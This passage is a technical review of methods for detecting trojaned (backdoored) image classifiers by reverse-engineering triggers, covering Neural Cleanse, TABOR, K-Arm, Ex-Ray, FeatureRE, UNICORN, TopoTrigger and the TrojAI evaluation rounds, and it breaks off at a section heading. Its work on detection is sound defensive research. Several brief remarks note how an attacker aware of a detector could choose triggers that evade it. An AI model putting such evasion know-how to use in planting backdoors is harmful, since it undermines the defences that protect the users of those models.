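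Guo, Wang and colleagues trained 112 networks on five datasets. For each dataset, the main experiment used one clean network and 20 trojaned ones, with triggers of different shapes, sizes and positions. They also applied TABOR's score to the masks from Neural Cleanse's search, which shows how much of the improvement came from the score and how much from the new search.

| Trojaned networks with the true target flagged, out of 20 | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse search, TABOR score | TABOR |
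|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Faces (LFW) | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| All five | 54 | 82 | 100 |

Changing only the score raised the total from 54 to 82, and the new search added the other 18. In these networks, then, most of the failure came from ranking labels by mask size. Guo, Wang and colleagues explain that the masks for clean labels were often about as large as the mask for the true target. The optimiser caused most of the remaining failure.

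TABOR's perfect total includes 11 trojaned networks, out of 100, in which it also flagged at least one clean label. On the five clean networks, TABOR raised no false alarms and Neural Cleanse raised two, but five networks are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Neural Cleanse's poor result on traffic signs is also hard to reconcile with its original tests. The traffic-sign triggers in the 2019 version of TABOR measured between 6 by 6 and 14 by 14 pixels, a range in which Neural Cleanse had reported success.

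The recovered triggers were still poor copies of the implanted ones. Guo, Wang and colleagues measured the overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 when the two masks coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. TABOR averaged 0.68 on digits but only 0.26 on the LFW faces, although it flagged the right label in all 20 of the LFW networks.

TABOR still assumes that triggers are small, since its search penalises large masks. TABOR acknowledges that an attacker could exploit this. The other methods here are also vulnerable, because attackers who know the test can choose triggers that it misses.

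Rah and Cho (2025), in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, avoid the assumption by running the search in the opposite direction. They start with an image that already carries the trigger, such as a handwritten 9 that the network classifies as 0, and measure the smallest change that moves it to each of the other labels. Most of the image still looks like a 9, so the change that restores the label 9 should be unusually small, however large the trigger is.

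They tested white squares of six sizes on handwritten digits, with 50 trials for each size.

| Trigger size (pixels) | Share of the image | Neural Cleanse | Rah and Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.1% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 × 2 | 0.5% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 × 3 | 1.1% | 98% | 96% |
| 4 × 4 | 2.0% | 94% | 96% |
| 8 × 8 | 8.2% | 0% | 98% |
| 16 × 16 | 32.7% | 0% | 94% |

Neural Cleanse's detection rate is above 90% for triggers up to 4 by 4 pixels and zero at 8 by 8. No sizes in between were tested, so the exact limit is unknown, but it is lower than the 18% of the image that the original tests found for digits. One likely reason is that Rah and Cho put the trigger only on 9s during training, so the trojan may not have worked on every class. The trigger size at which detection fails therefore depends on how the attacker trained the trojan as well as on the dataset.

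Their own method solves an easier problem because it starts from a triggered image, which Neural Cleanse doesn't need. Every image in the detection test carried the trigger, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. These could be common, because an ordinary 9 that a clean network misclassifies as 0 may also need only a small change to be classified correctly.

### Why the optimiser gets stuck

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traced many of the oversized masks to how Neural Cleanse represents a trigger. Neural Cleanse changes a pixel of value $x$ by $m(\Delta - x)$, where $m$ is the mask value and $\Delta$ is the pattern's colour at that pixel. The slope of this change with respect to $\Delta$ is $m$, so the optimiser can barely adjust a pixel's colour once its mask value is close to zero. The slope with respect to $m$ is $\Delta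 - x$, so a badly chosen colour gives poor guidance on whether the pixel belongs in the trigger. Tao and colleagues plotted the loss and found many local minima where the search can stop before it reaches the smallest trigger.

Neural Cleanse often produces a wide, faint trigger. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, its trigger for turning planes into dogs altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of images. Many of its mask values were below 0.1, but the trigger quickly lost its effect when Tao and colleagues trimmed it to fewer than 150 pixels. Their own search found a 39-pixel trigger that worked on 83% of images.

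They removed the mask and gave each pixel two variables, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b_p + 1)\,x_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b_n + 1)\,x_{\max}\Big)$$

The function tanh is flat at both ends, so a pixel can settle at no change or at a large change, and the optimiser can still move it back. The size penalty uses a stretched version of the same curve, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(b/10)+1)$. At $b = -3$ the pixel changes by only 0.2% of the full range, but the penalty is already 0.35. At $b = 3$ it changes by almost the full range, but the penalty is only 0.65. The total penalty is therefore much lower when a few pixels change a lot than when many change slightly.

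Tao and colleagues changed the norm as well as the optimiser. Their penalty behaves more like a count of altered pixels, while Neural Cleanse adds up opacity. If the 725 mask values in the plane example averaged 0.05, their sum would be about 36, close to the 39 of a solid 39-pixel trigger. Neural Cleanse may therefore have been only slightly off by its own measure.

On ImageNet, the difference in pixel counts was larger still. For eight pairs of classes, Neural Cleanse's triggers altered about 26,000 to 29,000 of some 50,000 pixels and worked on 42% of unseen images on average. The new search altered between 432 and 822 pixels and worked on 62%. However, these were natural triggers in a clean network. A better optimiser shrinks the triggers for clean labels as well as trojaned ones, so detection improves only if the gap in size between the two widens.

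The gain in detection was modest for ordinary patches. Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm, a scanner built on the mask-and-pattern method, and ran it on 300 TrojAI models. Accuracy rose by 2% from close to 90%, although in one example the recovered trigger shrank from 381 pixels to 86. The old search was evidently good enough to classify most of these models correctly, even when the trigger it recovered was several times too large.

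Research on the GRASP method, summarised in TrojAI's final report, suggests why a rough search often works. A trojaned network's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, so approximate copies of the trigger would also work. This would make it easier for a gradient search to find a working trigger, but the one it finds can be some distance from the attacker's original.

### Filters and warps

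A warp trigger bends the image slightly. Like a colour filter, it changes each pixel in a way that depends on the picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it exactly. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues moved the main constraint from the image to the network's internal features. Their method, FeatureRE, splits a network after its last convolutional layer. The first part, $A$, turns an image into feature values, and the second part, $B$, turns those values into a label.

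They observed that in trojaned networks a small group of features takes nearly the same values on every triggered image, whatever else the picture shows. When those features have those values, the network gives the attacker's label and disregards the rest. FeatureRE looks for such a group, which it describes with a feature mask $m$, and at the same time trains a small neural network $F$ to alter images so that they produce the required values:

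$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x) + m \odot t),\; y_t\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $y_t$ is the target label, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The list $t$ contains the average values of the chosen features over the altered images. Three limits keep the search from succeeding trivially. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the chosen features must vary little across the altered images, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

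FeatureRE reports a trojan if it can flip more than 80% of images within these limits. Size limits the search instead of serving as the score, since FeatureRE does not compare labels or look for an unusually small norm. Having few labels weakens the anomaly index but not this test.

Wang, Mei and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against TABOR, K-Arm and two other earlier detectors: ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to find suspicious ones, and DeepInspect, which trains a generator to produce triggers. Each group had 20 trojaned networks, and the last group used triggers that differ from image to image.

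| Networks flagged, out of 20 | Patch | Filter | Warp | Input-dependent | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

This is good evidence that detectors missed filter triggers because they assumed a small fixed patch. K-Arm caught every patch trojan but no filter trojans, and TABOR's better score for patches did not help it detect filters. TrojAI's contestants also had to treat filter triggers separately from patches.

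The evidence on warps is less clear. Tao and colleagues downloaded four networks with warp trojans, each trained on a different dataset, and computed the Neural Cleanse index using the original search and their improved one. The original search gave indices between 1.03 and 1.74, all below the threshold of 2. The improved search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15, so it flagged all four networks, though it still looked for a small set of pixels. They found that the networks had learned low-level features of the warp, such as curly lines, which a compact pattern can imitate. A network trained with a trigger that covers the whole image can therefore also respond to a much smaller one, which the original search failed to find in these four networks. FeatureRE's comparison did not include the improved search, so it does not show that detecting warps requires a search over internal features.

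FeatureRE still depends on choosing a suitable size limit. With the tightest limit on how far an altered image could differ from the original, it caught 18 of 20 input-dependent trojans and flagged no clean networks. With the loosest, it caught all 20 but also flagged three clean networks. A looser limit lets the search alter an image more, which makes it more likely to find a change that flips a clean network's prediction too.

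Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, went further and let the search learn the space in which to measure a trigger. They define a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a reversible transformation of the image, and $m$ and $t$ are a mask and pattern in the transformed space. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. A Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, shows what other choices can do. Brightening all 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 greyscale image by the same amount changes only one number in the transformed image, the one for average brightness. The same trigger has an L0 size of 1,024 in one description and 1 in the other.

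UNICORN learns the transformation while it searches for the mask and pattern, training one neural network to act as $\phi$ and another to reverse it. A search this flexible could learn to redraw any picture as the target class. To prevent this, UNICORN limits the mask's size in the new space and requires the altered image to look like the original. It also requires a small group of internal features to produce the target label when combined with features from unrelated images.

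Wang, Mei and colleagues tested UNICORN on nine network designs and eight attacks, including patches, faint blended patterns, three colour filters, warps and reduced colour depth. The recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average, so the same search can find working triggers for very different trojans, but the test does not measure how well UNICORN separates trojaned networks from clean ones. UNICORN keeps the assumption that a trigger is small in some space, but it learns a new space for each network, so mask norms from different networks have no common unit.

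## K-Arm and Ex-Ray: trojans that shrink late and clean models with small triggers

A label's recovered norm depends on how long its search has run, and an inspector with hundreds of searches can't finish them all. In TrojAI's Round 2, scanners had about 600 seconds per network, but Neural Cleanse could not finish one 23-class network in 15 hours. Wang and colleagues' shortcut is to finish mainly the searches with the smallest early masks, which helps only if the true target's mask is already among them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that it often is not. In a 14-class network from Round 2, the target's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps, so a shortlist of the five smallest left it out.

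### Searches that shrink late

Their scanner, K-Arm, treats the choice of which trigger search to continue as a multi-armed bandit problem. The problem is named after a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In K-Arm, each "arm" is one trigger search. A network with $N$ classes has $N$ searches for universal triggers and $N(N-1)$ for triggers that work on a single source class, for a total of $N^2$ arms, or 529 for 23 classes.

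In each round of search, K-Arm works on one arm until it finds a smaller mask that still flips 99% of the images, or gives up after ten passes through them. Every arm gets two rounds as a warm-up. After that, K-Arm picks an arm at random 30% of the time, and otherwise continues the one with the highest score:

$$A(l) = \frac{\lVert M_1(l)\rVert_1 - \lVert M(l)\rVert_1}{\text{time}(l)} + \frac{10^5}{\lVert M(l)\rVert_1}$$

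Here $M_1(l)$ is the first mask that worked for label $l$, $M(l)$ is the current one, and time($l$) is the time spent on that label so far. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise shrinking, but its text describes a reward for it.)

Suppose one mask has shrunk from 3,000 to 2,000 in ten units of time, and another from 1,000 to 950. The first scores 100 + 50 = 150 and the second 5 + 105 = 110, so K-Arm continues with the larger mask. Once both searches have nearly stalled, the score depends almost entirely on size, so a mask of 200 scores about 500 and a mask of 400 about 250.

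The rate of shrinkage is informative because a clean label's mask can start small and then stop shrinking, while the target label's mask keeps shrinking. In TrojAI model 15, the target label had the smallest mask after one round of search. In model 18, the target label's mask stayed larger than many others until round 5 and became the smallest only later.

Many other trojaned networks behaved like Model 18. Shen and colleagues took 100 trojaned networks from each of TrojAI's first four rounds and recorded where the target label ranked by mask size. After the warm-up, the target label had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of them. A longer search raised the share to around 90%, where it levelled off. In the remaining networks, a wrong label still had the smallest mask at the end.

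K-Arm uses the rate of shrinkage only to decide where to search. It still judges a TrojAI network by size, reporting it as trojaned if the smallest mask has a norm below 300. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) found implanted patches of 85 to 3,200 pixels in Round 2. K-Arm can therefore detect a network with one of the largest patches only if the network also responds to a much smaller trigger.

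According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, the scanner that stimulates individual neurons. The bandit accounts for only part of the reduction. In Round 2, Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds per network, ABS 1,527 and the basic K-Arm 1,957. Adding a pre-screening step cut K-Arm's time to 141 seconds and lowered its accuracy from 76% to 75%. Because training on mislabelled triggered images tends to raise the target label's score even when the trigger is absent, this step drops any label that rarely gets a high score on clean images, regardless of trigger size.

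### Triggers that work on one class

Class-conditional triggers cause a different kind of miss, which a longer search cannot fix. Let $\delta_{s\to t}$ be the size of the smallest change that moves images of class $s$ to label $t$. A change that works on every class also works on each one, so the universal search must return at least the largest of these values:

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\ge\; \max_{s\neq t}\, \delta_{s\to t}$$

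Suppose a clean network's source classes need perturbations with norms between 55 and 70 to reach the target class. If a trojan lowers the norm for one source class from 60 to 10, the universal search still returns a norm of at least 70, because its trigger must also work on the class that is hardest to move, which is probably not the one the attacker chose.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested Neural Cleanse on 1,376 traffic-sign networks with triggers of this kind. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target in 89 networks (6.5%) and flagged 3,096 of the 57,792 clean labels (5.4%), so the target was barely more likely to be flagged than a clean label.

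Neural Cleanse would reject even the attacker's own trigger, because it looks for triggers with a 99% success rate across the 42 classes other than the target. In one version of the attack, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and 4.7% of images from other classes, which averages to about 7% over those 42 classes.

The universal search overstates the norm more when the attacker confines the trigger more strictly to its source class. When Tang and colleagues added only mislabelled triggered images from one class, the trigger also worked on other classes, with a success rate of 54.6% across all classes. To confine it, they added triggered images from other classes with correct labels, as TrojAI's engineers did. Making these just 0.1% of the training data kept the success rate outside the source class to 12.1%. They also found that Neural Cleanse detects a trigger more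 easily when the trigger works on more of the other classes.

The remedy is to search each pair of classes separately, but a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has 999,000 pairs. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse took two weeks to scan one such network. K-Arm, with pre-screening and a check described below, took about 4,000 seconds and correctly classified all 13 test networks, six of which were trojaned. Searching by pairs also compares classes that closely resemble each other, and a small trigger often exists between such classes even when no attacker has planted one.

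### Small triggers that nobody planted

*EX-RAY* describes an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a natural trigger, a small change that flips the output although nobody trojaned the network. Adding a 25-by-25-pixel patch to the corner of hummingbird photographs makes the network classify 78% of them as juncos, another kind of bird. When magnified, the patch resembles a junco's eye and beak. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares such weaknesses to software bugs, which attackers can exploit even though nobody introduced them deliberately.

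TrojAI's image classifiers were especially prone to natural triggers because the artificial traffic signs they classified could look very similar. Model 123 of Round 2 was a clean network, but two of its classes were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch that looked like the target class's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse classified the network as trojaned.

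Liu and colleagues ran ABS on the training sets of three rounds. For each round, they chose a limit on trigger size at which ABS missed few trojans. The counts show how many networks had a working trigger within that limit.

| TrojAI round | Size limit (pixels) | Networks with polygon trojans | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 254 of 276 (92%) | 218 of 552 (39%) |
| 3 | 1,600 | 235 of 252 (93%) | 208 of 504 (41%) |
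| 4 | 1,200 | 137 of 143 (96%) | 355 of 504 (70%) |

A limit loose enough to catch nine in ten trojans also flagged at least four in ten clean networks. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest implanted patch in Round 2, ABS flagged more than 400 of that round's 552 clean networks. Liu and colleagues attribute the jump in Round 4 to the drop in the number of clean images, from 10–20 to 2–5. A patch that flips every image is easier to find when there are fewer images, so the recovered norm also depends on how much data the inspector has.

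Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, tested Round 3 networks by pasting squares of nine sizes onto clean images and counting how many sizes changed the output, rather than by recovering a trigger. Trojaned networks tended to respond to more sizes, and a cut-off of three separated the groups best, but the two distributions overlapped. With squares of one random colour, the test caught only 54% of trojaned networks. If colours were independent, four of them would catch about 96%, and accuracy did peak at four. It then fell because each extra colour also made clean networks more likely to respond. Some clean networks responded almost exactly as trojaned ones did, and Zhang and colleagues found no way to tell them apart.

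Trigger size separates clean from trojaned networks better in some settings. In *CLIP-Inspector*, the Neural Cleanse mask size for the suspect class averaged about 9,900 in clean networks and between about 570 and 4,900 in trojaned ones, depending on which of four kinds of attack was used. These averages do not show how often an individual clean network fell in the trojaned range.

### Telling natural triggers from implanted ones

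K-Arm checks for natural triggers by comparing the sizes of two triggers, one for each direction between a pair of classes. If two classes look alike, small patches can turn each into the other. An implanted trigger usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches both ways and divides the score for one direction by the score for the other. In a clean Round 4 network, the triggers between classes 4 and 20 were about equally small in both directions. In a trojaned one, the trigger from class 13 to class 1 was small, but the reverse trigger was much harder to find.

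This check raised K-Arm's accuracy from 75% to 89% in Round 2, from 79% to 91% in Round 3 and from 80% to 89% in Round 4. The ratio of two norms was evidently more useful than either norm alone, although an attacker who implanted a trigger in each direction might defeat it.

Ex-Ray goes further and compares features. It takes a trigger that another scanner has found and asks whether it works through the features that distinguish the two classes, as the junco's beak does. It first splits the network at a late layer into $g$, which turns an image into a set of feature maps, and $h$, which turns the feature maps into a label. For images $x_v$ from the source class $V$ and $x_t$ from the target class $T$, it then looks for the smallest mask $M$ that satisfies

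$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_v) + M\odot g(x_t)\big) = T$$
$$h\big(M\odot g(x_v) + (1-M)\odot g(x_t)\big) = V$$

Swapping the masked features between the two images must swap their labels. Ex-Ray runs this search over random pairs of images from the two classes, and the resulting mask, $M_1$, marks the features that separate the classes.

It then repeats the search using source images and the same images with the trigger added. The resulting mask, $M_2$, lists the features through which the trigger works. Ex-Ray calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

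$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \,\min\Big(\sum M_1,\; \sum M_2\Big)$$

If $M_1$ contains ten feature maps, $M_2$ contains six and five are in both, the overlap is 5/6 of the smaller mask, and Ex-Ray classes the trigger as natural for any $\beta$ below 0.83. Because the search is partly random and there are few clean images, the masks for a natural trigger sometimes overlap very little. Ex-Ray therefore also tests whether each mask can replace the other and still exchange the labels of more than 80% of images. It reports a network as clean if every trigger the scanner found is natural.

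The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by hiding the source class's features as well as by adding the target's. In one clean Round 3 network, one-way masks, which only turn the source into the target, shared a single entry even though the trigger was natural, while the two-way masks shared many.

Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to three scanners, including one from the research institute SRI International. They tested SRI's scanner once with its trigger search alone and once with the classifier that SRI had trained to interpret the results. The table covers Round 2 networks with polygon triggers.

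| Scanner | Trojaned networks caught, before → after | Clean networks flagged, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71% → 88% |
| Neural Cleanse | 180 → 127 of 276 | 332 → 73 of 552 | 48% → 73% |
| SRI, trigger search only | 164 → 112 of 276 | 272 → 97 of 552 | 54% → 69% |
| SRI, with classifier | 120 → 119 of 146 | 17 → 9 of 158 | 86% → 88% |

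(For Neural Cleanse and SRI's trigger search, the paper prints a total of 252 trojaned networks, but its accuracy figures match the 276 in the Round 2 set.)

Ex-Ray raised ABS's accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points across all the TrojAI rounds and trigger types tested. Accuracy somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the first three rows have two clean networks for every trojaned one, so a scanner that called every network clean would be right 67% of the time. Neural Cleanse with Ex-Ray is only six points more accurate than that. More importantly, Ex-Ray cut ABS's false alarm rate from 39% to 3%, but raised the share of trojans it missed from 8% to 28%.

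Ex-Ray's mistakes follow from its assumption about features. It cleared a trojaned network whose trigger was a red polygon, because the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white. It also flagged a clean network in which two signs were so alike that almost any specks could turn one into the other. An attacker who knows about Ex-Ray could choose a trigger that resembles the target class.

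Ex-Ray does let a scanner look for much larger triggers. Liu and colleagues set ABS's trigger size limit to 600 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image to look for composite trojans, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car and an aeroplane in one picture. ABS alone flagged all five trojaned networks and all 20 clean ones. With Ex-Ray, it still flagged all five trojaned networks but only four of the clean ones.

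They also tried to remove both kinds of trigger by retraining five clean and five trojaned CIFAR-10 networks. Before retraining, the average recovered trigger was 25.8 pixels for the natural triggers and 19 for the implanted ones, so size hardly distinguished them. After retraining, the natural triggers had grown about twofold, to 60.2 pixels, and the implanted ones fivefold, to 97. This suggests that how much a trigger grows under retraining may distinguish the two kinds better than its initial size does, though the experiment covered only ten networks.

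### Natural triggers across TrojAI

Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's test team looked for natural triggers in its own clean networks. For each round, the test team took each contestant team's best detector and picked out the clean networks that at least half of these detectors had called trojaned. This gave 126 of 1,730 clean networks, or 7%, across the first 12 rounds, which included text as well as images. The share was 14% in Rounds 1 and 5 but only 3% in Round 2, where ABS alone had flagged 39% of the clean training networks. The best detectors could probably reject most natural triggers by then, since K-Arm and ABS with Ex-Ray were near the top of the leaderboard.

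The clean networks that the detectors wrongly flagged tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes. This is surprising, because IARPA had introduced adversarial training in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers. It may have made clean networks harder to classify for some other reason. The pattern did not hold in every round, and the detectors correctly classified many other clean networks with the same training settings.

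A separate experiment tested directly for natural triggers in the traffic-sign classifiers of Round 11. For both clean and trojaned networks, the team optimised patches to cause a consistent misclassification. Some patches were in the top right corner of the 256 by 256 image and measured 48, 32 or 16 pixels. Others were on the sign itself and covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of it. The 5–15% range matched the implanted polygon triggers.

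The large corner patches worked on most images even in clean networks, apparently because the network treated the patch as the main sign. The small corner patches typically worked on less than 20% of images. Small patches on the sign did better, but only trojaned networks had a group of them that worked on more than 80% of images, and in many of these cases the search had recovered the attacker's trigger. When the search started from a class that the attacker had targeted, 73% of the patches above 80% produced the attacker's chosen label. After the team removed the patches that overlapped with implanted triggers, clean and trojaned networks looked much the same. At a fixed size, the success rate distinguished implanted triggers from natural ones, because TrojAI's implanted triggers worked almost every time.

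The content of a patch mattered as well as its size. Plain black squares and random noise had no effect when placed in the corner, whatever their size, and optimised patches always worked best.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not appear to distort TrojAI's scores. But the experiment is weak evidence on false alarms, because only one of Round 11's 108 clean networks was mistaken for trojaned by half of the teams. Repeating it on Round 3, where 11 of 144 clean networks were, would be a better test.

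A natural trigger can also be large. Reese and colleagues describe an aerial-photograph classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so an army could disguise a base by building a pitch beside it. They propose scoring this kind of weakness by the rise in error rate, not by trigger size, when one attribute of the scene changes and the true class stays the same.

### TopoTrigger: size as one feature among several

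TopoTrigger, from *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), still uses the norm of the recovered trigger but no longer relies on it alone. It starts from Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern, but its search pushes an image away from its correct label without specifying a target. This avoids a separate search for every label, although the image may move to the nearest wrong label instead of the attacker's. TopoTrigger therefore runs the search three times for each image and penalises any trigger that resembles an earlier one.

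A further penalty discourages scattered specks. As a threshold falls from the highest mask value to the lowest, the pixels above it form patches. Each patch first appears at a local peak and later merges with one that has a higher peak. The penalty adds up the squared differences between the mask values at which each patch appears and merges, leaving out the most prominent peak. For peaks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 separated by valleys at 0.2, it is $(0.7-0.2)^2 + (0.4-0.2)^2 = 0.29$. A single compact patch has no penalty, whatever its size or outline.

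For each trigger, TopoTrigger records the share of pixels in the mask, its position and spread in each direction, the number of separate pieces and their sizes, and how strongly it flips the label. Reese and colleagues also list colour as a feature. A small neural network, trained on networks known to be clean or trojaned, uses these measurements to classify a new network as one or the other. It can learn that a small mask in many pieces is more likely to be adversarial noise than a sticker.

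On Round 4, TopoTrigger reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse. Its AUC was 0.89 without the penalty on scattered pieces, and 0.85 with one search per image instead of three. These tests removed parts of the search rather than individual features, so they don't show how much the size of the mask contributes to the detection result.

The comparison also favours TopoTrigger because it trains on networks labelled as clean or trojaned, which Neural Cleanse does not use. When Hu and colleagues cut the training set from 800 networks to 25, TopoTrigger's AUC fell to 0.77. This is still well above Neural Cleanse's AUC, but an inspector who receives a single network from a stranger may not have even 25 similar labelled networks.

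## TrojAI image and object-detection rounds: detection by trigger size and type

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned TrojAI's first round partly to test whether a trigger's size affects how easily detectors find it.

NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the data page for Round 1, describes an experiment with three factors: network architecture, trigger area, and the share of the target class's training images that carried the trigger. The training set had 1,000 five-class traffic-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned. Each trigger was a single-colour polygon covering about 6% or about 20% of the sign, give or take 4 percentage points. NIST plotted detectors' cross-entropy against each factor, found no clear pattern, and concluded that none of the three predicted how hard a trojan was to detect.

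Round 1 is the programme's cleanest test of trigger area because NIST set the area deliberately. But its results include only scatterplots judged by eye, with no correlation coefficient, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The polygons may also have been too small for an effect to appear. Even a polygon covering 24% of a sign covers a smaller share of the picture, and in its original tests Neural Cleanse failed only when triggers exceeded a threshold of 18% to 39% of the picture, depending on the task.

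### Harder triggers and a flat AUC

The next three rounds used more varied triggers. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes Round 2, which added colour filters, triggers that work on only one or two source classes, and networks with 5 to 25 classes. Polygon triggers now covered 2% to 25% of the image, and NIST recorded this area but no longer controlled it. Round 3 kept the same design and added adversarial training, according to NIST's *image classification dec2020*. *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced subtler triggers, several triggers in one network, and triggers that fire only under certain conditions.

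Reese and colleagues list the AUCs that three teams reached in these rounds with trigger inversion. Purdue University's team built K-Arm and Ex-Ray.

| Round | Change in the test | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polygons that work on every class | 0.91 | – | – |
| 2 | Filters, and triggers for one or two classes | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Adversarial training | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
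| 4 | Subtler, multiple and conditional triggers | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Purdue's AUC hardly moved, SRI's rose and Indiana's fell. A flat AUC does not show that the new triggers were as easy to detect as the old ones, because the teams rebuilt their detectors for each round. To separate the two, the test team ran detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on one another's models. Purdue's Round 2 detectors worked well on Round 2, carried over a little to Round 3, and did poorly on Round 4. Some of its Round 4 detectors worked well on Rounds 2 and 4 and tolerably on Round 3. The later triggers had evidently defeated the earlier detectors, and Purdue's improvements made up for it. (Some of the loss also came from specialisation, since one team's Round 3 detector did badly on both Round 2 and Round 4.)

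Neural Cleanse allows a rough comparison across rounds because its basic test stayed the same. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) reports AUCs for it of 0.50, 0.63 and 0.61 on Rounds 1 to 3. It performed at chance in Round 1, even though every trigger in that round was a universal patch, the kind it was designed to detect. Sikka and colleagues attribute the improvement after Round 1 to the larger number of classes, which gives the anomaly index more labels to compare. A single AUC per round therefore mixes the effect of the trigger with the effects of the network and the detector.

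### How the sensitivity analysis works

NIST's analysts tried to separate these effects in a study that Reese and colleagues include in the final report. They knew each model's settings, such as trigger size, number of classes and number of training epochs (passes through the training data), and whether each detector had classified the model correctly. They wanted to know which settings predicted a detector's mistakes.

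The analysts first plotted average cross-entropy at each setting, which can hide interactions between settings. They then analyzed correlated settings, but this analysis depended on two subjective cut-offs, and they could not reproduce its findings with their later method. They settled on decision trees and trained one for each detector. Each tree applies a series of tests to a model, such as whether the trigger covers at least 6% of the object, and then predicts whether the detector is right or wrong.

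To measure how much each setting contributes to a tree's predictions, they used Shapley values. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ settings, and let $v(S)$ be the tree's expected prediction when only the settings in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of setting $i$ for one model is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of setting $i$ is the average change in the prediction when that setting becomes known, over every order in which the settings could be revealed. Suppose a tree predicts an 80% chance that a detector is right when no settings are known. The prediction rises to 85% if only the trigger's size is known, 90% if only its type is known, and 99% if both are known. Size adds 5 points if it is revealed first and 9 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 7 points. The Shapley value of type is 12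 points, and the two values add up to the full rise of 19.

The analysts averaged the absolute Shapley values over all models and interpreted the result as an approximate shift in accuracy. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a high sensitivity to trigger size doesn't show whether large or small triggers are harder to detect.

Partial dependence shows which values of a setting matter. The analysts give every model the same value of the setting, leave its other settings alone, and average the tree's predictions:

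$$\text{PD}_i(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} T\big(a,\, x^{(j)}_{-i}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the tree, $M$ is the number of models, and $x^{(j)}_{-i}$ is all the settings of model $j$ except $i$. Reese and colleagues warn that their sensitivity plots do not show whether a value helps or hurts detection. To determine that, they examined the detectors' actual accuracy above and below a chosen cut-off.

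The trees reproduced the detectors' successes and failures with F1 scores of about 95% to 97% in the image rounds. These scores may partly reflect memorisation, because the analysts put no limit on the trees' depth and scored them on data that included the models they were trained on. There were also few models compared with the possible combinations of settings, with about 300 models for about 900 million combinations in Round 4.

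The analysis also pools very different detectors and treats them as black boxes. A detector qualified if its AUC was at least 0.85, its cross-entropy was below 0.5, and it had processed more than half the models. Some detectors used trigger inversion, while others looked for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without searching for a trigger. In Round 10, the team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), known for its weight statistics, supplied 15 of the 70 detectors and Purdue supplied seven. An effect of trigger size in this pool therefore describes the leaderboard's entries as a group and does not show how the norm of a recovered trigger behaves.

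### Trigger area in the object-detection rounds

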